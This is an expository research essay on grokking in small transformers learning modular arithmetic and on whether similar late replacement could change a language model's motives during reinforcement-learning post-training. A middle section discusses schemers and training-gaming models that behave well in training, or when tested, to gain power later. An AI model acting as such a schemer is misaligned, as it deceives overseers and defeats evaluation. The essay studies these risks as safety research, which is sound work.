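# Grokking experiments and frontier reinforcement-learning post-training: how far the comparison holds

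## Grokking, reinforcement-learning post-training and the idea of late replacement

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a neural network has fitted its training data. The network first memorizes its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. Much later, with the same data and training procedure, it comes to answer new ones correctly too. Researchers found the effect in small networks that learn arithmetic tables. It has since entered arguments about the far larger language models behind AI assistants, because developers shape those models' behavior with a further round of training that rewards some responses over others. If a small network can replace one solution with another long after its training score has stopped rising, a language model might similarly replace one motive with another late in training, without any change in the reward. How far the comparison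 holds depends on what causes the replacement in small networks, and on whether a similar cause operates when developers train a model by reward.

### Gradient descent, weight decay and grokking

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the desired ones. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates whether raising each weight would increase or reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces it. This is gradient descent (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, when the batches are random), and the learning rate controls the size of the move. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. To see whether a network has learned more than its training examples, researchers test it on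 data held back from training.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on tables of operations such as addition or division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as a clock does at 12). Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn what the symbols meant only from the equations. In the best-known run, on division with half of all equations in the training set, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly moved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, so at the batch size of 512 used in most of the experiments, a million steps is roughly 100,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic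 interpretability*, later worked out from the weights the rule such a network learns for modular addition.

A delay this long is unusual even on these tables. Power and colleagues saw it when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize at all. With more data, training and test accuracy rose nearly together. On one table, with 25–30% of the equations in training, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. Google's people and AI research group, PAIR, calls grokking "a contingent phenomenon" that disappears when model size, weight decay or data size is wrong for it. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that changing where the network normalizes its internal signals also dramatically changes how fast it groks.

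Weight decay needs a closer look, because much of the argument turns on it. It is a term in the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The usual optimizer in large-scale training is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* and which, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), has become the default in many software frameworks. In the form that current libraries use, its update for a single weight $w$ is

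$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} \;-\; \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight-decay coefficient. $\hat m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The right-hand term moves the weight to reduce the loss. The left-hand term multiplies the old weight by a number slightly below one, regardless of the data.

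If the gradient term vanished, the weight would shrink in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, and after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps it would be smaller by a factor of about 2.7. That number of steps is the decay timescale. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, show that it also measures how far back the weights "remember": the current weights are a weighted average of past updates, in which updates much older than the timescale count for almost nothing. A solution learned early therefore fades over a few timescales unless fresh gradients keep renewing it. (In Loshchilov and Hutter's original version the decay is not multiplied by the base learning rate, so coefficients from the two conventions do not compare directly.)

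Most of Power and colleagues' experiments used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight-decay coefficient of 1, which gives a decay timescale of 1,000 steps. Their usual budget of 100,000 steps was 100 times as long. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* gives 0.01 as a common coefficient. At the same learning rate, that would make the decay timescale 100,000 steps, equal to the whole budget.

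In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) examine why a network keeps changing after it gets every training example right. The standard loss for such tasks, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the correct answer's logit (the network's raw score for that answer) grows, even at 100% accuracy. Larger logits normally require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Suppose the network contains two internal mechanisms, or circuits, that both give the right answers in training, one by memorizing them and the other by applying a general rule. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. The more efficient circuit loses less to weight decay, so gradient descent gradually strengthens it at the other's expense. Memorizing requires more weight with every added example and the rule does not, so the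 rule becomes more efficient once the training set exceeds some critical size.

Varma and colleagues checked the logic in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was right on all inputs and a memorizing one that was right only on the training inputs. Gradient descent could adjust the strength of each table. With the general table more efficient but slower to learn, it started to grow appreciably only around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing table. When the general table was made less efficient, it never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss, without a delay. The simulation shows that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but because it used hand-built tables instead of learned circuits, it cannot show that every real case works this way.

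The exchange of memorized answers for a rule is an instance of late replacement, in which a solution learned early is replaced, after performance has levelled off, by another that already fits, or nearly fits, the training objective. Varma and colleagues' mechanism does not guarantee that the new solution is better. When they took networks that had grokked and trained them further on a dataset well below the critical size, the networks returned to memorizing and test performance collapsed, which they call "ungrokking". They had to change the data to produce this effect, but training displaced the rule even though it still fitted the smaller dataset perfectly.

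Weight decay cannot be the full explanation, though. To show how late generalization can begin, Power and colleagues ran the million-step division example using plain Adam without weight decay, as they report in their appendix. In their comparisons, weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed for generalization relative to most other interventions.

### One step of reinforcement learning on a language model

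A language model first learns to predict text during pre-training, and all later training is called post-training. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a score determines which of them become more likely. A common reinforcement-learning algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where "policy" means the model considered as a rule for choosing outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, describes the algorithm in full.

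A step begins with a question $q$. The current model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, each a complete response or sequence of actions that the training system then scores; DeepSeek used 16 per question. For mathematics, a rule compares the final answer with the known one. For code, the system runs test cases. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek used a reward model, a separate network trained on judgments of which responses are better. Each rollout $i$ thus receives a reward $r_i$, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a rollout scored than the average of the rollouts in its group:

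$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 15 are right, the single wrong answer has an advantage of −3.87 and each right one only 0.26. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and another, DAPO, discards questions on which no rollout succeeds.

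The update then changes the weights so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_i\Big]$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability that the model being updated gives to rollout $i$, divided by the probability that the model which produced it gave. Rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative ones less so. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range in a single update. The last term, $\beta D_i$, is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, often an earlier copy of itself. With $x_i$ for the reference model's probability of the rollout divided by the current model's, $D_i = x_i - \log x_i - 1$. This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$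 sets its strength.

This procedure differs from the arithmetic experiments in two ways. First, the training examples are on-policy data, meaning that the current model generates them and they change as it changes, while Power and colleagues' network saw the same equations thousands of times. Second, the advantage behaves differently from cross-entropy at saturation, the point at which training accuracy or reward is close to its maximum and stops rising. Cross-entropy still gives a memorizing network a gradient after it reaches perfect accuracy. But if all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator in the advantage formula is zero and the reward contributes no gradient. Any further change in a language model that always earns full reward must therefore come from something other than the reward.

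The KL penalty is a poor candidate for driving late replacement because it acts on what the model writes. Two models that gave the same probability to every rollout, including its reasoning text, would receive the same penalty even if their inner workings differed greatly. Weight decay does act directly on a model's inner workings.

### From equal reward to late replacement

The argument about motives rests on the observation that reward constrains a model's behavior in training but leaves open what produces that behavior. A motivational profile is the set of aims or dispositions that explain why a model behaves as it does in training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a study written at the funder Open Philanthropy, distinguishes several profiles that could all do well. For example, a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins might want the coins, something else that nearly always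 goes along with them, or the reward itself. Or it might want something unrelated, such as paperclips in the distant future, and collect coins because a good record will put it in a position to gain power later. Carlsmith calls this last kind of model a schemer. Both the schemer and the model that wants reward are training-gaming, which means that they behave well in training because they reason about how they are scored or what training will do to them.

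If these profiles earn the same reward, some other feature of training must determine which one a model ends up with, and two such features could favor different profiles. One profile may come first because it is easiest to reach from the model's starting point. Training may favor a different one once reward is equal, for example because it takes less weight or computation to implement. Carlsmith calls such considerations "extra criteria"; machine-learning researchers use the term "inductive biases" for whatever leads a learning process to one solution over another apart from the data. Given enough training, the profile that came first might not last.

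Grokking has been used as evidence that training overwrites its early solutions. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) centres on the distinction between high path dependence, where the route through training determines which model results, and low path dependence, where similar training runs converge on the same simple solution whatever happened early on. Hubinger offers grokking as a good example of low path dependence, because the network does "a bunch of random stuff" for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm. He leans slightly towards low path dependence overall but treats both as plausible. In the notes to the talk, a questioner reports that grokking does not happen without weight decay, and Hubinger agrees that weight decay is the main driver. This is wrong as a general claim, because Power and colleagues' paper includes a run that grokked without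 weight decay. Late replacement therefore depends less on weight decay than the exchange assumed, but it is harder to identify what else drives it.

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) list "grokking-like phase transitions which wipe out early circuits" among the possible mechanisms of low path dependence. In one of their diagrams, training seems to settle on one of two features, one of which might have a desirable safety property, until a third feature arises and destroys both. A developer who examined the model halfway through training would draw the wrong conclusion about the finished model. In another diagram, a grokking-like route leads from one apparent end state to the other, but training stops before the model takes it. They say they are mostly agnostic about which picture is right.

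Carlsmith doubts that grokking supports everything Hubinger concludes from it. He points out that a network could reliably end at a particular algorithm even if that algorithm depends on the order in which training had to build its parts. This seems correct. Many runs on one arithmetic table can show that the network's disordered early state had no lasting effect, but they do not show that a network which already had some other well-formed solution would abandon it. Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes does matter.

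Another gap in the analogy is that a change in a model's motivations may be harder to detect than grokking. A model that has memorized its training equations and one that has learned the rule give different answers on held-out equations, so anyone can observe the change from one to the other. Two motivational profiles may differ only in situations that the developers never test, or in which a schemer would take care to behave well.

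### Either direction

Carlsmith describes late replacement in both directions. Training might first produce a model with long-term aims of its own and then turn it into a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker doesn't have to reason about why good behavior serves a distant end. Or a reward-seeker might come first and give way to a schemer, if training favors simple goals strongly enough. He thinks the disadvantage of the schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs any gain in simplicity. If so, a schemer is most likely to arise by forming early and not being replaced, and a training process that kept replacing its early solutions would be mostly good news. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more, so he thinks low path dependence favors the schemer. They disagree about which extra criteria are strongest, and therefore about whether late replacement makes schemers more or less likely.

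In Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model, a motivation is fit to the extent that the actions it produces in training cause it to survive and to influence the AI's behavior in deployment. In *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Mallen names three broad families that can be about equally fit: motivations that aim at reward or at influence for its own sake, schemers, and kludges, which are patchworks of narrower habits that together happen to score well. Which family emerges then depends on what he calls implicit priors, which play the same role as Carlsmith's extra criteria. Mallen also suggests a way for a bad disposition to disappear. A schemer carries machinery for checking whether good behavior still serves its long-term goal. If that machinery has nothing to do during training, it may atrophy, leaving a model that simply seeks reward or influence and is still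 misaligned.

The atrophy story is a conjecture. OpenAI found that later checkpoints of one training run sided with the grader more often, which is some evidence that motives in real models change during reinforcement learning. But a trend over a run does not show that one motive replaces another after reward has levelled off.

### Four conditions

Varma and colleagues' ingredients, with the length of training added, give a test that applies to networks learning arithmetic and to language models learning from reward alike. Late replacement needs all of the following:

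1. Two solutions both fit the training objective, or nearly so.
2. Training learns one of them faster.
3. Some pressure still favors the other after saturation.
4. Training lasts long enough for that pressure to act.

The whole argument about motivational profiles assumes the first condition, which is less secure than it looks. If the schemer's extra reasoning reduces its reward even slightly, ordinary reward pressure will work against it, and there is no need to appeal to inductive biases. The second condition is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can yet confidently identify a profile from a model's weights. Without this condition, there may still be a preferred solution, but it would dominate from the start, as the general table did when Varma and colleagues equalized the learning speeds.

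The third and fourth conditions are hard to tell apart from a run's results alone. Power and colleagues tried one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, on which the network never generalized within its training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table. Either nothing was moving it towards a rule, or something was and the run ended too soon. When the pressure is weight decay, the decay timescale helps because it gives a rough number of steps to compare with the length of the run. There is no such estimate for other pressures.

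## Modular addition: how a small transformer replaces memorization with a rule

Researchers best understand the late switch from memorization to a rule in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. They know which rule the trained network computes, and they can make the network lose that rule by changing the size of the training set and training further.

### The task and the rule

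In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues gave the network inputs of the form "a b =" and trained it to output a + b modulo 113. They trained it on about 3,830 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs (30%) and tested it on the rest. The network had four attention heads and a layer of 512 neurons. Training ran for 40,000 epochs using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight-decay coefficient of 1. Each step used the whole training set, so one step is one epoch. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low and approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

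The rule turns addition into rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/113$. Adding $b$ means turning by a further $2\pi b/113$, and sums of 113 or more wrap around automatically. The network does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency $k$, it places $a$ at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so counting from 0 to 112 goes around the circle $k$ times.

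The first layer converts a and b into the sines and cosines of these angles. The attention heads and neurons then multiply them together to get the angle of the sum, using the school identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$

with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, and its counterpart for the sine. Finally, the output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

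where the $\alpha_k$ are positive constants. Every cosine in the sum equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer and is smaller for any other $c$.

A single frequency would leave near-ties. At $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At $k = 35$ the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines separates it from the right one. The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, used the same rule with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. Training thus reliably produced the same kind of algorithm, and the random starting weights determined how many frequencies it used and which ones.

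There is strong evidence that the network computes its answers this way. The formula above accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything from the logits except the part the formula describes, test loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the neuron layer that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

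### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Once the researchers knew the final frequencies, they went back through the training run and used two measures to track how far the rule had developed at each point. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its logits, so it falls once the rule can produce right answers by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed. A memorizing network spreads its answers over many frequencies, so removing five barely raises its loss. Excluded loss therefore rises when the training answers come to depend on the rule.

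Up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high. The network was memorizing and did not yet use the frequencies it later relied on. From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, training and test loss were both flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means that the network was relying less on memorization and more on the rule to fit the training examples. The sum of the squared weights fell over the same period. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation.

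In the last phase, cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000, test loss suddenly dropped and the squared weights fell sharply. The network had already learned the rule by then, but test accuracy had stayed low because the memorizing part of the network was still adding wrong answers on unseen pairs. Accuracy improved when weight decay removed that part. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this at earlier points in the run by deleting the frequencies the rule doesn't use, which made the network more accurate before it had grokked.

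The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore comes near the end of a gradual replacement of memorization with the rule. Behavior on new inputs may also be the last thing to change in a language model, so anyone watching only its behavior could notice the change late. The two measures are hard to apply to language models because they require knowing the rule that the network will end up with, and Nanda and colleagues describe them as specific to small networks on this one task.

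Memorization finished at around epoch 1,400 in all five networks, but the two later phases came at different times. The amount of training data mattered more. Networks trained on 30–50% of the pairs grokked, more slowly with less data. Those trained on 60% or more generalized immediately, and those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalized by epoch 40,000.

### Why weight decay favors the rule

Varma and colleagues explain these results by efficiency, meaning how well a network produces large logits from small weights. They consider a network trained to convergence on a dataset that then gains one example. A network trained on the larger dataset should not be more efficient than the original, because it would also have done better on the smaller dataset, and training should have found it there. Efficiency stays the same if the original network already answers the new example correctly, but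 otherwise the network needs extra weight to fix the mistake and becomes less efficient.

A network that applies the rule can handle a new training example without a larger weight norm, while one that memorizes nearly always needs a larger norm to store it. For a handful of examples, memorization surely requires a smaller norm than the rule does. The critical dataset size is the point at which the two require the same norm.

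To test the premise, they trained networks that could contain only one of the two circuits. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random answers, which leave no rule to find. To isolate the rule, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric pattern. They then compared the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that the networks needed to produce logits of the same size. The norm rose with dataset size for memorization but stayed flat for the rule. The results varied a lot between networks, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than networks that used the rule.

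The theory also predicts that stronger weight decay will speed up the replacement without changing its direction. The critical dataset size depends on which circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same output, and the strength of weight decay doesn't affect that.

Ungrokking provides a test of the theory. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they had learned the rule, then continued training them on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten random seeds at each of seven sizes. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. Test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero on the smallest subsets, and some runs on subsets of about 800–1,000 pairs settled at around 70%. The curves of final test accuracy against dataset size were almost identical at different strengths of weight decay, both here and on most of the other arithmetic and symmetry tasks they tried.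 This is good evidence for the theory, because the curves could easily have differed.

One result from Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with Varma and colleagues' account, which implies that the strength of weight decay should not determine whether a network generalizes. With modulus 53, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized at a weight-decay coefficient of 1 but did at 5. They suggest that memorizing such a small table requires only small weights, so stronger decay is needed before training favors the rule. The simpler explanation is training time, because the same number of epochs contains five times as many decay timescales at the higher setting. Running the weaker setting five times as long would help decide between the two explanations.

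Near the critical dataset size, the theory allows for a mixture of the two circuits, so test accuracy can rise late but only to a middling level. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six runs showed it clearly, and one of them ended at 83% test accuracy. The count is low, but finding semi-grokking depends on luck, since the two circuits have to be almost equally efficient in the same network.

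In many other runs, test accuracy levelled off at a middling value and later changed again. In one, with 1,532 pairs, it rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then went to 100% as the weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a more efficient version of the rule. Test loss rose again at 32 million epochs, and they don't know why.

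These runs help distinguish a network with no pressure towards the rule from one that has not trained long enough. Nanda and colleagues' failed runs used 20% of the table, about 2,550 pairs. Varma and colleagues got full generalization from 1,532 pairs with almost the same network. The 20% runs very probably had the same pressure towards the rule but needed more than 40,000 epochs.

The comparison between semi-grokking and ungrokking also shows that a network's starting weights affect the result. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that already had the rule kept about that accuracy with less than half as many. Varma and colleagues also found that, on the same data, networks that started with the rule ended at a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. They conclude that a single critical size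 is an oversimplification. Even on this simple task, a rule that a network already has can survive under conditions in which a network trained from scratch would struggle to find it.

### How long the replacement takes

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the decay timescale is 1/(0.001 × 1) = 1,000 steps. The network generalizes after about ten timescales, and the full 40,000-step run spans 40. Weight decay alone would shrink a weight to less than a 20,000th of its size in ten timescales and to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it in 40, so anything that gradients did not renew would have vanished long before the end. Memorization lasted as long as it did because the cross-entropy gradient kept rebuilding it while it helped reduce the training loss.

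Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, give a general account of why the process has a fast part and a slow part. They study training in the limit of very small steps, where the weights $w$ follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla F(w) - \lambda w$$

with $F$ the training loss and $\lambda$ the weight-decay coefficient. If $\lambda$ is small, the first term dominates at the start and the weights move quickly to a point where the training loss is at a minimum. In a large network such points are not isolated. They form a continuous surface, and every point on it fits the data equally well. Once the weights reach the surface, the first term vanishes and weight decay starts to pull them towards zero. Part of that pull would spoil the fit, and as soon as it does so the gradient pushes back. The rest of the pull runs along the surface, where the gradient does not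 oppose it. So the weights slide slowly towards solutions with a smaller norm, over a time of order $1/\lambda$. In discrete steps that becomes $1/(\eta\lambda)$, with $\eta$ the learning rate.

A 20 × 20 table of numbers illustrates this. The table has rank 3, meaning that three patterns generate all of it. The model is given half of the entries and has to fill in the rest. It fits the visible entries by time 1. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it keeps extra patterns until about time 100, when all but three begin to fade, and it recovers the true table by about time 10,000.

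The theorem shows that the weight norm falls, but not that a smaller norm improves generalization. It covers regression, where the network predicts numbers and its weights settle down, but not classification with cross-entropy, where the weights would grow forever without decay. Nanda and colleagues train modular addition as classification, so the theory offers a well-motivated but unproven explanation of that case.

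Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that the whole sequence, from early fitting through a long period of poor generalization to eventual success, occurs in a much simpler model, linear regression with more adjustable weights than training examples. Gradient descent quickly fits the part of the weights that affects predictions on the training examples. The other part has no effect on those predictions, so fitting the data leaves its random starting values unchanged, and they make predictions on new inputs wrong. Only weight decay changes this second part, multiplying it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. Halving the weight decay therefore roughly doubles the time to generalization but hardly changes the time needed to fit the training data.

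Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, identifies directions in which the weights can move without changing any training prediction, though predictions on other inputs change. In linear models, the late part of generalization depends only on the weights' components along these directions, which shrink on the weight-decay timescale. Kim also trained a network on modular addition under different settings and found that the delay before generalization grew almost exactly in proportion to the predicted timescale (an exponent of 1.01, where 1 is exact). The theory does not cover AdamW or the formation of new internal features, both central to Nanda and colleagues' networks.

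How many timescales the change takes depends on how far the norm has to fall. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that, up to a constant factor,

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\lVert w_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert w_{\text{rule}}\rVert^2}$$

where the two norms are those of the memorizing network and of the network after it has generalized. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, with half of the pairs in training, the squared norm was typically about 3,900 at memorization and about 300 afterwards, a ratio of 13. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 1, decay alone would need about 1,280 steps for that, because the squared norm shrinks twice as fast as the norm. The measured delay averaged 1,000 steps. Used as a forecast at the moment of memorization, the law was off by 35% on average.

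They also varied the weight decay, with ten runs at each setting. The last column of the table shows the average step at which networks generalized, divided by the decay timescale.

| Weight-decay coefficient | Decay timescale (steps) | Runs that generalized | Average step | In decay timescales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1.3 |
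| 0.3 | 3,333 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 500 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 87 |
| 5 | 200 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

Truong and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.01 to weight decay too weak to create a gap between the norms. But those runs lasted only 15,000 steps, or 15% of one decay timescale, so the norm had too little time to fall. At 2 and 5, by contrast, weight decay was so strong that the network never built up a large memorizing solution. The threshold for this must depend on the set-up, since Nanda and colleagues' networks did grok at coefficients of 3 and, with modulus 53, 5.

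The table also helps resolve a contradiction in the appendix to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. A sentence there states that less weight decay makes grokking slower, but gives about 3,000 epochs at a coefficient of 0.3, 5,000–10,000 at 1 and 20,000 at 3, which would make it faster. The main text and the caption of the figure it refers to both support the stated trend, so the first and last numbers have most likely been swapped. Switching them back makes the coefficient multiplied by the number of epochs 6,000 at 0.3, 5,000–10,000 at 1 and 9,000 at 3, close to the constant product that an inverse law predicts. As printed, the product would range from 900 to 60,000. Truong and colleagues' networks also took longer to grok as the coefficient fell from 1 to 0.1.

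The decay timescale is still only a rough guide. In AdamW runs the norm falls more slowly than it would under weight decay alone, presumably because gradients keep renewing some of the weights. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) puts the rate at about 0.24 of the pure-decay rate. Truong and colleagues measured a rate of 0.0014 per step for the squared norm, which is also slower than the 0.002 expected from decay alone. They concluded that AdamW speeds up the decay because they compared their rate with 0.001 instead.

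The proportionality is also unreliable over wide ranges. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits 297 runs that grokked and finds that the time to generalization varies as the weight decay to the power −0.64 and the learning rate to the power −0.50. With those exponents, making weight decay 100 times weaker makes the time to generalization about 19 times longer, rather than the 100 times that proportionality predicts. The fit explains 73% of the variation, and the fraction of data used for training has a steeper effect than either setting. Truong and colleagues found a deviation in the opposite direction when they reduced the learning rate by a factor of 20 and the time to generalization rose by a factor of about 120. Extrapolations from these networks to a training run with much weaker decay could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

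In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks whose norm was left alone generalized when it reached a value that hardly varied between runs. Holding the norm above that value delayed generalization but did not prevent it, which fits with the fact that some networks grok without weight decay. Varying the norm changed the delay by a factor of about 19, compared with about 2 for the learning rate. This supports the view that a falling norm helps to cause grokking.

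Another reason for caution in applying these laws to other systems is that, according to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), the delay scales as $1/(\eta\lambda)$ both in networks that learn new internal features and in models whose features never change. In Xu and colleagues' linear regression, where the features are fixed, leftover noise fades and no second mechanism takes over from a first. A delay of this length in a language model would suggest that weight decay was responsible, but researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether one circuit had replaced another.

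### The four conditions in modular addition

Modular addition clearly meets the requirement that two solutions fit the training data. Memorization and the rule both give 100% training accuracy, and experimenters can produce a network that relies almost entirely on either. Modular addition also has no circuits of intermediate speed and efficiency between these two, though real tasks may. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation of the sharp transition relies on this gap. A language model uses many circuits at once, which vary widely in speed and efficiency, and they expect efficiency to be harder to define there because no circuit fits the training data perfectly. That makes a gradual shift among many partial solutions more likely than an abrupt switch from one solution to another.

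The difference in learning speed is also clear, and it depends on how much of the table is used for training. Trained on 30% of the table, the network memorizes those entries by epoch 1,400 but needs thousands more epochs to complete the rule. Trained on 60%, it learns the rule straight away, so there is no memorized solution to replace. Varma and colleagues do not explain why the rule is slower to learn, so their theory cannot predict which of two solutions a network will learn first on a new task.

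This case gives the most direct evidence for the pressure that continues after saturation. That pressure is weight decay, which favors whichever solution needs less weight for the data at hand. It can therefore work against the solution people want, as happens in ungrokking. Applying the result to motives would require knowing whether a good or a bad disposition takes less weight to implement, and modular arithmetic provides no evidence about that.

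Networks with ample data needed between one and ten decay timescales to generalize. That range is closer to a minimum than to a typical figure for late replacement. The run on 1,532 pairs took 18 million epochs to generalize fully, which is 18,000 timescales at Varma and colleagues' standard settings. When two solutions need nearly the same weight, the pressure to switch is weak, and even a run many timescales long may end with the first solution still in place.

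## Delayed generalization without weight decay or repeated data

The modular-addition networks were trained with strong weight decay and saw the same examples thousands of times, whereas reinforcement-learning post-training uses weak weight decay and makes few passes over its prompts. These differences are evidence against late replacement in language models only if delayed generalization depends on strong weight decay or repeated data. Researchers have tried removing each condition, and the results are much clearer for weight decay than for repetition.

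### Why training without weight decay often stalls

Without weight decay, a network that has memorized a small share of the addition table usually stays at chance accuracy on the rest. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) show that in many cases rounding error stops the network from learning the rule, rather than a lack of pressure towards it. They trained a one-layer transformer and a small fully connected network on arithmetic modulo 113 without weight decay.

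The problem lies in the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. With $z_c$ for the logit of answer $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

and the cross-entropy gradient on the right answer's logit is its probability minus 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than $10^{-7}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer leads every other by about 17, the computer can lose the other terms of the sum, set the probability to exactly 1 and return a gradient of exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The wrong answers' logits still receive small gradients, but these are not enough. When the researchers took a network that was generalizing and cut off the gradient from the right answers at epoch 6,000, its progress stopped.

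When the network trained on 40% of the table, collapse began before test accuracy rose at all. With more data, the network began to generalize but stopped when collapse began. Collapse came later if the softmax used 64-bit arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the softmax's exponential with a function that grows only linearly, equal to $x+1$ for positive $x$ and $1/(1-x)$ for negative $x$. With this change, networks trained on 40% of the table generalized late without any weight decay, and their weight norm rose substantially as they did so. Grokking therefore doesn't require a falling norm, though a falling norm may be how weight decay produces it.

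The logits become so large because scaling them up is an easy way to reduce the loss. In a network of $L$ layers without bias terms, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies every logit by $c^L$. Once the network gets every training answer right, scaling up the logits reduces the loss without changing any answers. After memorization, the gradient increasingly aligns with the direction that scales up the weights. Their cosine similarity reached 0.9 in the output layers (1 would be perfect alignment), so most of each update goes into making the network more confident.

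To test whether this causes the delay, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of the gradient $g$ that points along the current weights $w$:

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{w\cdot g}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

With the method, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without an earlier memorization phase. The method also beat the best weight-decay setting tested on modular addition.

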